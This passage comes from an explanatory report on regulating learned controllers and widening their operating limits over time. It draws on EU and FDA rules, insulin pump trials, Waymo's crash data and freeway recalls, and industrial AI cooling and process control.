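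- Class I: developers can apply existing functional safety standards in full.
- Class II: existing standards don't fully fit, but developers can identify other methods that provide the missing evidence.
- Class III: nobody has yet identified methods that would be sufficient.

The report also distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, AI that runs alongside one, and AI that can't affect safety because other parts isolate it. Its suggested protections include a supervising function that keeps the AI's behaviour within safe limits. This gives engineers a reason to move the safety function out of the network and into conventional parts, since the class of the technology then matters less. However, a technical report sets no requirements, so manufacturers can't claim to comply with it as they can with IEC 61508.

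The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 and sets special rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct it at all times, and it must record data on its safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must keep for a year. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. An independent body must assess any such system that uses machine learning to perform a safety function.

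A learning controller is legal in a European factory as long as it operates within a fixed boundary. For example, a robot arm may learn a faster path between two conveyor belts, but not to reach over the barrier beside them. Control theory supports a similar arrangement, in which the controller adjusts freely within a fixed outer limit. The rules fit frozen networks less well, because a network that stopped changing before delivery is hardly "self-evolving" in the ordinary sense, even though its behavior can be just as hard for engineers to predict.

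The EU's AI Act, a general law from 2024, would have added duties on training data, record-keeping and human oversight for AI safety components in machinery. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that this law removed machinery from the Act's full high-risk regime and requires the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act.

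European trade unions object. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake doesn't engage, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but can't create one, and that workers should not have to wait until 2028.

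The same amending law also postponed the AI Act's own duties, and the machinery rules are due when those duties begin, so their complaint about the wait is weaker than it looks. The Machinery Regulation already includes some of what they want, such as the record of safety-related decisions, at least for self-evolving systems. Their other worry is harder to answer, because nobody knows yet how completely the Commission will carry the AI Act's requirements into the machinery rules, and manufacturers are designing the machines of 2028 now.

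The amending law also narrows what counts as a safety component. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for efficiency, convenience or performance. An AI monitor that guards a cooling plant would therefore count as a safety component, while a learned controller that saves the plant electricity would not count on that ground. This is sensible for designs that keep the safety function in conventional parts, but a provider could label a controller as an optimiser when its mistakes could still hurt someone.

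### Approving a change before it exists

If every retrained version of a frozen controller needs another approval, improvements reach users slowly. Medical regulators have gone furthest in solving this.

In December 2022, the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make, and can later make them without a new application as long as it follows the plan. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA advises manufacturers to propose only a few specific changes that they can verify.

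Take an invented insulin pump with a frozen learned controller, which can deliver at most 2 units of insulin an hour. The manufacturer wants to retrain it every six months, and its plan might look like this:

1. Only the weights will change. The inputs, the type of patient and the 2-unit cap stay the same.
2. Each new version will run on 1,000 simulated patients that the developers have kept out of training. Time in the healthy glucose range must not fall. Time spent dangerously low must not rise by more than 0.2 percentage points in any age group.
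3. A version that passes goes to 500 users for a month before everyone else gets it, and the old version returns if serious low readings become more common.

The first retraining raises the time in the healthy range from 70% to 73%. But for patients over 65, the time spent dangerously low rises from 2.0% to 2.5%, so the manufacturer can't release it. A second attempt brings that figure down to 2.1%, which is within the limit, and after the month's trial every user receives the update without the FDA reviewing it first. A year later, the manufacturer wants to raise the cap to 3 units an hour. The plan didn't include that change, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

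The AI Act reaches a similar result in a different way. It requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the law, after a "substantial modification". A change that the provider planned for in the first assessment does not count as one. For systems that keep learning in service, Article 43 also excludes changes that the provider set in advance and documented. Under the Act, a later model of the pump could therefore adjust itself to its wearer every night, indefinitely, without a new assessment, as long as it stayed within a range stated in the original file.

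| Invented change to the pump | FDA, with an approved plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining that passes the agreed tests | Release without a new application | No new assessment if the original file covers it |
| Retraining that fails for one age group | No release under the plan | Not among the changes fixed in advance |
| Nightly adjustment to the wearer within fixed bounds | Allowed if the plan covers automatic changes to individual devices | Not a substantial modification if fixed in advance |
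| Raising the cap from 2 to 3 units an hour | New application | New assessment if it affects compliance or the intended purpose |

The AI Act's duties for AI in products such as this begin in August 2028. Article 43 does not remove the separate review of changes under the EU's medical device rules. For machinery, Article 43 isn't on the list of AI Act requirements that the Commission must carry over. But the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification similarly excludes changes the manufacturer foresaw or planned.

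Both schemes are thus more open to learning in service than the FAA or the aviation standards committee. One reason may be that a faulty insulin pump harms one patient at a time, while a controller fault on an airliner can kill hundreds. Another may be that patients differ so much that a single fixed setting works badly for many of them.

Under these plans, the chance that a worse controller passes the tests grows with each retraining. Suppose a worse version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer retrains 20 times and tests each attempt on the same simulated patients, the chance that at least one bad version passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test cases each time. Congress also sought to keep small changes under successive plans from accumulating without review. It requires a competitor that seeks clearance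 by showing equivalence to an existing device to compare its own device with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved.

Controllers are also harder to test than diagnostic software. A program that reads scans can be rerun on old scans, because its output doesn't change them. A different insulin dose changes the glucose readings that follow, so old records can't show how a patient would have fared with the new controller. The manufacturer needs a simulator or a trial, and if it uses a simulator, the plan depends on how accurate that simulator is.

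The plan could perhaps have included the higher cap from the start if the manufacturer had named the trial that would have to succeed first. But six months of ordinary use under a cap of 2 units an hour would provide little evidence about a cap of 3, for the same reason that flying an aircraft with clipped commands provides little evidence about wider ones. Such plans are therefore best suited to changes within a fixed limit.

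### Approving a use together with a context

In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr, Danks and Topcu (2023) argue that a single approval before use can't cover all the conditions an autonomous system will meet on public roads or in open airspace, because nobody can fully specify them. They propose that certifiers instead approve pairs of a use and a context. Certifiers would start with a few pairs for which models and formal analysis indicate that the remaining uncertainty is small. As evidence comes in from testing and use, they could add pairs and remove those that turn out badly.

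For example, a regulator might approve a drone to photograph crops over empty farmland by day. Photographing them at night or spraying them by day would each be a new pair of use and context. A good record at night photography would only partly support approval for night spraying. If the regulator later learns that low sun blinds the camera, it can withdraw approval for the hour before sunset and leave the rest in place.

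Drug approval is the model for starting with tight limits and changing them later. Researchers test a new drug first on a few dozen volunteers, then on a few hundred patients, and then often on thousands. The regulator approves it for a particular illness and group of patients, continues to collect reports of side effects, and may extend or narrow the approval later. Trials of that size can easily miss a side effect that affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, and regulators have accepted for decades that only surveillance after approval can find the rarest ones.

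The comparison with drug trials makes controllers look better than they should in some respects. Developers often revise a controller between stages, so the earlier results apply to a different product, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same throughout. Drug trials also usually have a control group, which shows what would have happened without the drug. With controllers, one unusual storm could trigger the same software fault across a whole fleet in an afternoon.

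Choosing the contexts is also hard, because a certifier can only define a boundary using variables that somebody has thought of. On the X-15, a list of approved pairs would have revealed the danger from the wingtip probe only if it had included every component carried on the flight and someone had asked how thin air affects each one.

Even so, approving pairs is better than granting a general licence because it forces the applicant to state where the evidence comes from. It also makes it routine to narrow an approval. Regulators who can only approve or ban a system may hesitate to act on early signs of trouble, because a ban costs the manufacturer much more than losing approval for one pair.

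### What the caution costs

Freezing a controller prevents bad updates but doesn't protect against changes in its environment. A building's cooling fans wear out, its filters clog and its tenants install more computers, while the frozen network keeps issuing commands that suited the building during training. Conventional controllers also become outdated, but engineers usually know which assumption has failed and which gain to adjust. With a frozen network, the first sign may be a slow rise in errors that looks like noise.

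The FAA makes the developer responsible for considering the full range of conditions over the product's life, and would handle later departures from those conditions the same way it does for any other aircraft system. EASA advises authorities to ask how an operator will detect worsening performance and changes in the data. Both approaches depend on someone noticing a problem, and both leave a delay between noticing it and fixing it, which is when review does the most harm.

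We can estimate that harm for an invented case. Suppose 10,000 machines run around the clock, and a known fault causes one serious injury per million hours. A 90-day review of the correction means 21.6 million more hours with the fault, or about 22 injuries. Suppose also that releasing the correction at once carries a 5% chance of introducing a fault ten times as dangerous, which takes 30 days to find. That fault would cause 72 injuries in 30 days, so the expected number is 0.05 × 72, or about four, and the review does more harm than good. If the new fault could be 100 times as dangerous as the old one, the expected number rises to 36, and the review prevents more injuries than it causes.

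The case for a slow review depends mostly on how much harm a bad correction could do, and a tight limit on the controller's authority can cap that harm. A regulator can reasonably let a manufacturer update a tightly limited controller quickly, and should be slower with one that has more freedom. Alternatively, the operator can switch to the conservative configuration during the review and accept lower performance for 90 days. This works only if the fallback can do the job for that long, which an emergency brake can't.

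The objection with the most historical support is that a restricted approval creates pressure to expand it. Once a manufacturer has one, its customers, staff and investors are waiting for the next stage. The regulator has already approved the system once, so refusing the next step can look like admitting a mistake. Because each step is small, none seems to warrant a new review of the whole system. Boeing increased MCAS's authority fourfold and kept the original failure classification.

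Late standards delay products under some regimes and legal duties under others. In aviation, an aircraft can't fly with a new system until the regulator approves it, so a late ED-324 delays the products. With the AI Act, legislators postponed the duties, citing late standards and slow preparations by national authorities, and manufacturers could go on selling. A staged scheme that postpones duties in this way will tend to allow deployment before the evidence is available, however its stages are defined.

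Drug regulators have met this problem too. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets some medicines onto the market on early signs of benefit, on condition that the company later confirms the benefit in a full trial. Some companies took many years to do so, while patients went on taking the drugs. In 2022, Congress let the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before approval, in the same act that created predetermined change control plans. A regulator of learned controllers could similarly make each wider limit expire on a fixed date unless the promised evidence has arrived.

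## What happened when limits were widened in service

Manufacturers and regulators have loosened the limits on several systems already in use, including insulin pumps, driverless taxis and cooling plants. Both the amount of evidence they had beforehand and the results varied widely.

### Insulin pumps with lower targets

An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose. Too much insulin can make a person unconscious within hours, while high glucose does most of its damage over years, so a cautious designer sets a high glucose target. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016 as the first pump of this kind, had a target of 120 mg/dL, within the 70 to 180 range that doctors treat as healthy. Users could not choose a lower target.

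The 670G also had a monitor and a fallback. If it had given insulin at its highest automatic rate for four hours, or at its lowest for two and a half, it prompted the user to take a blood test. Without one, it eventually returned to preset doses.

In the trial behind the approval, 124 people used the pump at home for three months. The share of time their glucose was in the healthy range rose from 66.7% to 72.2%, and the share at or below 70 mg/dL fell from 5.9% to 3.3%. The trial had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from the attention that trial participants receive.

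Messer and colleagues (2020) followed 92 young people in ordinary use and found that 30% had given up the automatic mode within six months, often because of the safeguards' alarms and extra blood tests. These users lost the mode's protection as well as its other benefits. Repeated needless switches to the fallback, which engineers usually count as safe errors, had led people to abandon the safer system.

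Medtronic's next algorithm could aim for 100 mg/dL, gave correction doses by itself and left automatic mode less often. In the FLAIR trial, published in 2021, 113 people aged 14 to 29 used both algorithms for 12 weeks each, in random order. Their glucose was in range 67% of the time with the newer algorithm and 63% with the 670G, a difference of about an hour a day. It was below 54 mg/dL, a dangerously low level, 0.46% of the time with the newer algorithm and 0.50% with the 670G. Control therefore improved with the wider limits, without any measurable increase in danger, but the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the lower target because Medtronic had changed several things at once.

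The company began selling the new pump, the 780G, in Europe in 2020. The FDA approved it in April 2023, more than two years after the FLAIR results appeared. For an American user who would have gained an hour a day in the healthy range, that delay meant more than 800 additional hours outside it.

The iLet, from Beta Bionics, relies much more on learning. The user enters only a body weight to start, then announces each meal as usual in size, smaller or larger. The pump calculates doses from glucose readings and keeps adapting them for as long as the person wears it, so the controller continues to learn in service. The glucose target stays between 110 and 130 mg/dL. In a 13-week randomised trial of 326 people, published in 2022, iLet users spent 65% of the time in range, compared with 54% for those who kept their usual treatment. Time below 54 mg/dL was the same in both groups.

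Severe low-glucose episodes, in which the person needs someone else's help, occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 without it. That is about ten episodes among iLet users and about three in the comparison group, which was half the size. The difference could easily be due to chance, and a 13-week trial is too short to tell whether it is real. The FDA cleared the pump in May 2023.

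| Trial | Comparison | Time in range | Time dangerously low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670G, 2016 | Before and after, same people | 66.7% → 72.2% | At or below 70: 5.9% → 3.3% |
| FLAIR, 2021 | 670G against its successor | 63% against 67% | Below 54: 0.50% against 0.46% |
| iLet, 2022 | Usual treatment against the iLet | 54% against 65% | Below 54: no difference |

The rows cannot be compared with each other because the iLet trial recruited people whose glucose was harder to control, but within each row, automation with more freedom did better than what it replaced. Insulin pumps are an unusually favourable case for widening limits because the sensor measures the relevant danger directly, thousands of readings accumulate in weeks, and researchers can run a randomised trial.

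### Raising a speed limit without a service record

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, was the first international rule for cars that drive themselves while the driver looks away from the road. It allowed automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a barrier between the two directions of traffic. In practice, this limited its use to motorway traffic jams. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must bring itself to a stop.

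In June 2022, the responsible UN body raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes, with effect from January 2023. It can have had very little experience on which to base this decision. Honda had leased 100 cars with such a system in Japan since March 2021, and Mercedes-Benz had begun selling its own in Germany only in May 2022.

Raising the speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h increases the stopping distance of a car that brakes at 5 m/s² from about 28 metres to 130. The sensors therefore have to recognise a stationary obstacle nearly five times as far away. During the ten seconds that a driver may take to respond to a request, the car covers 167 metres at the lower speed and 361 at the higher one. Driving in slow traffic jams provides almost no evidence of how the system would handle either problem.

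The amendment did not raise the permitted speed of any existing system, because each manufacturer still had to get its own system approved. Mercedes raised its speed limit in smaller steps than the rule allowed. In December 2024, Germany's regulator approved its system for 95 km/h, and only in the right-hand lane. The limits therefore widened gradually because of the manufacturer's caution and the case-by-case approval, even though the regulation itself had not widened them gradually. Too few people have used these systems for anyone to calculate a meaningful crash rate.

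### Waymo's first 270 million miles

Waymo has the largest record of any driverless service. It began as a Google project in 2009, with trained drivers at the wheel, and opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix suburbs in 2020. By early 2023, its cars had driven a million miles with nobody at the wheel and had two collisions of the kind that drivers would normally report to the police (Waymo, 2023).

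Waymo's weekly rides then rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had covered more than 270 million driverless miles, doubling its total about every five months since the first million. This resembles the growth that confidence bootstrapping would allow, but Waymo was not following that rule, which permits no mishaps and assumes the system does not change.

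The company also opened each city in stages, first to employees, then to people from a waiting list, then to everyone. In Houston, more than 100,000 people from the list rode between February and August 2026, when the service opened to all. Freeways usually come last. Waymo began carrying the public on them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, nearly two years after it started driverless freeway tests with employees.

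Waymo's latest comparison, published in September 2026, covers five metropolitan areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The figures by city on Waymo's safety data page run to March 2026:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, human drivers |
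|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 0.57 | 2.03 |
| San Francisco | 67.1 | 0.70 | 7.25 |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.91 | 2.42 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.70 | 3.35 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.93 | 6.60 |

Waymo's own crash rate varies by less than a factor of two, even between Phoenix, where it has driven the most, and cities it entered much later. This is encouraging evidence that its performance transfers to new cities. But Atlanta's rate is based on only about five crashes, so the true figure there could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.2.

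The human rate varies much more, and it has a large effect on the claimed benefit. It comes from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so Waymo's researchers adjust it by assuming that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Even under the extreme assumption that every injury crash is reported, the human rate would fall from 3.91 to about 2.66 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 73% lower, rather than 82%. The researchers also adjust for where in each city the cars drive, but they lack the data to adjust for the time of day.

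Serious crashes are rarer. The reported reduction implies about three over the 220.6 million miles to March 2026, compared with about 50 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the count could have been this low by chance even if the true reduction were only 82%, which would still be a large improvement.

Deaths remain too rare for a comparison with human drivers. RAND calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. Waymo's total is now close to that distance, but in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. RAND's benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

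Waymo's staff or partners did most of this research, though others can check the crash reports, which the company must file with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses a method that needs no mileage data, comparing the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving. If a system is especially good at avoiding one type, that type should make up a smaller share of its crashes. The results agree with Waymo's finding that crashes at intersections fell the most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites a study of insurance data covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

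All this is strong evidence that Waymo's service on city streets causes fewer injuries than the driving it replaces. But the human benchmark leaves out freeways, which Waymo added last, so the evidence doesn't show how safe the service was there.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

The first serious trouble with freeways came within six months of opening them to the public. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and later news reports give this sequence for 2026:

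| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past closure signs into work zones in Phoenix, and Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | After freeway driving has resumed, seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area, and Waymo restricts it again |
| 16 June | Waymo begins installing new software |
| 25 June | Freeway service begins to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
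| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from the state's freeways |

In May, Waymo's cars drove between the cones marking closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the work zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. The new version was meant to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it detected a possible one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures.

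California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that the changes had not been enough. Its spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. In another incident that month, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in every market, and that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect work zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the restriction.

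Later in November, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars twice on the same day, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, a fault that new software had already corrected. The other concerned closed lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways.

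Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the eleven incidents in October and November. But even if the incidents were independent, eleven without an injury would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in four such incidents cause an injury.

The incidents were also not independent. Five cars made the same mistake on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so one unusual closure can cause an error in every car that passes. The incidents therefore provide even less evidence than their number suggests.

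Approving whole freeways was also a poor way to define the operating domain. A map of approved freeways still includes lanes closed for construction, and crews can close a lane overnight. Keeping the car within its domain therefore depended on its recognising cones and signs, which it failed to do. A more conservative first step would have been to keep the car off any freeway section with planned roadworks, and to hand over to a remote operator when it encountered an unexpected cone. Waymo adopted parts of this approach after the May incidents.

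Narrowing the limits again was easy, however, because Waymo owns all the cars and freeways were a separate stage. Waymo and the DMV could reverse that stage without stopping service on city streets. The weak point was the decision to return to freeways, which Waymo began to do nine days after it started installing the June update and four days before it finished. The recall report gives no freeway mileage, so the incident counts before and after the update can't show whether it lowered the rate.

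### School buses and flooded roads

Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States while the bus's red lights are flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus near children who were getting off. Waymo updated the software by 17 November and filed a recall in December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too early.

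Authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo refused because it believed the update was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). More incidents occurred in Austin the following month, and the NTSB is investigating them. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had worked. NHTSA said in a filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

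NHTSA has not yet reached a finding, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The fleet also grew over the year, and schools had started watching for its cars, so the count could have risen even if the rate fell. Still, Waymo could have avoided streets near schools for an hour or two each morning and afternoon while it tested the repair, and it would have lost few rides.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. NHTSA confirmed that Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on the service while engineers worked on a permanent solution.

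Crash statistics include hardly any of these faults, because a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury count. An operator that widened its limits whenever the crash rate looked good would miss them. Recalls are also an incomplete measure, since they don't show how many injuries the service prevented.

### From advice to control in industrial plants

In 2016, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. In 2018, DeepMind announced that a new version was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met the safety constraints. The plant's own control system checked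 the chosen settings against the operators' limits before applying them. Operators could take over at any time, and if the AI system's predictions became uncertain or it broke a limit, the plant returned to its conventional rules.

DeepMind kept the system within a narrower range of settings than the equipment could handle, and acknowledged that this gave up some savings. The saving in cooling energy still grew from 12% at the start to around 30% after nine months. DeepMind attributed the growth to additional data, so the tight limit did not stop the system from improving. DeepMind planned to widen the range later, but did not estimate in its announcement how much more energy that would save.

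Later projects have reported smaller savings in different settings. In 2022, DeepMind and Google researchers, working with the equipment maker Trane, described a learned controller that cooled two commercial buildings with 9% and 13% less energy than the existing controls. Meta reported in 2024 that a controller trained in a simulator had cut supply-fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% in one of its data-centre regions.

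In a cooling system, a large volume of chilled water warms slowly, so a monitor has minutes to react. The conventional controller can also do the whole job, though the electricity bill is higher. Cooling is therefore one of the few cases where an operator can return to the conservative configuration and stay there indefinitely.

In January and February 2022, the Japanese control company Yokogawa let a reinforcement-learning controller run a distillation column for 35 days at a chemical plant then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. Until then, operators had adjusted the valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not handle that part of the process. The engineers trained the controller in a simulator and checked it against past plant data before connecting it. It kept the product within specification. ENEOS Materials adopted it permanently after about a year of use and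 reported using 40% less steam than under manual control.

The year of operation covered the changes between winter and summer, which the first 35 days could not. The controller now had a record in a wider range of conditions, but it still ran the same part of the same plant. The reported saving is also measured against manual valve operation, which is easier to improve on than a good automatic controller.

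### A rocket that hardly needed its adaptive controller

NASA has not yet needed to widen the limits on the Space Launch System's adaptive controller, which can only multiply the conventional command by a bounded number. Early versions let that number range from 0.5 to 2. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number mostly stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 on the uncrewed Artemis I launch in November 2022.

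The exception came about two minutes after launch, when the two boosters were burning out. They never lose thrust at exactly the same moment, and the imbalance pushes the rocket's nose sideways. The adaptive controller responded more strongly then, as the engineers had expected, and stayed well within the range their simulations had predicted.

The controller was also more active in roll than predicted. Later analysis suggested that friction in the bearings on which the main engines swivel caused this, and simulations that included the friction showed the same extra activity. This small discrepancy is perhaps the most useful result of the flight, because the model was wrong in a way that nobody had planned to test, and the adaptive controller responded to the error without causing trouble.

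The flight is good evidence that the adaptive controller does no harm when little goes wrong. But because the conventional controller was already doing well, the flight is almost no evidence that the adaptive one would save a rocket in trouble. Evidence of that still comes from simulations and the earlier F/A-18 flights. VanZwieten and colleagues name three rockets, including the first Delta III, that were lost in the 1990s because of modelling errors and that such a controller might have saved. If NASA ever wants to loosen the controller's bounds, a series of uneventful launches will do little to support the change.

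### What waiting costs

Some of these restrictions had measurable drawbacks. People spent an hour a day longer outside the healthy glucose range with the 670G's cautious algorithm than with its successor's. DeepMind's system might have saved more electricity with wider limits. Tight limits on automated cars may also lead to deaths that wider limits would prevent.

Kalra and Groves made this argument for RAND in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy of allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. They ran the comparison under hundreds of assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Under nearly all of them, the early policy saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades. The early cars save a few lives each year, and their experience on the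 road helps later versions improve sooner.

If Waymo's figures are right, and if each Waymo mile replaces one driven by a person, every million miles prevents about 3.2 injury crashes. Waiting a year to add two million miles a week would then lead to about 330 more injury crashes. The true number would be lower, because taxis also drive empty between passengers.

One reply is that early accidents can turn the public against the technology. RAND's argument depends on early release bringing the better cars sooner, and a bad enough accident could delay them. Suppose the early cars are 10% safer than human drivers, the later ones are 80% safer, and both would cover the same distance each year. Delaying the later cars by one year would then cancel out the lives the early cars save in eight. After the accident in San Francisco, Cruise lost its California permits, and in December 2024 General Motors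 stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. But Waymo kept expanding, so one company's failure did not hold back the whole industry.

Another reply is that the early risk can fall on people who haven't agreed to it, such as a road worker behind a line of cones. Someone who tries a new insulin pump, by contrast, has agreed to it and receives the benefit. A lower average death rate does not compensate a group whose risk has gone up. This seems a good reason to require stronger evidence for particular situations, such as work zones and school buses, even when the overall record is excellent.

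RAND's argument is also against waiting, and a conservative configuration is a way to deploy sooner. Waymo carried passengers in the Phoenix suburbs years before it could have justified driving them everywhere. The loss from caution is then the difference between a small service and a large one, which is much less than the loss from having no service at all. It can still be substantial if the operator or the regulator keeps the first limits after the evidence supports wider ones.

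None of these cases includes a comparable system that started with wide limits, so it is unknown how much the early limits contributed to these good results. FLAIR comes closest because it compared tight and loose limits in the same people, but by then Medtronic had several years of experience with the 670G. Cruise expanded faster than Waymo and did worse, but it also had different software and managers. If Waymo had opened in ten cities at once, it might have had the same crash rate, or it might have had ten times as many cars on the road when one first encountered a closed freeway lane.
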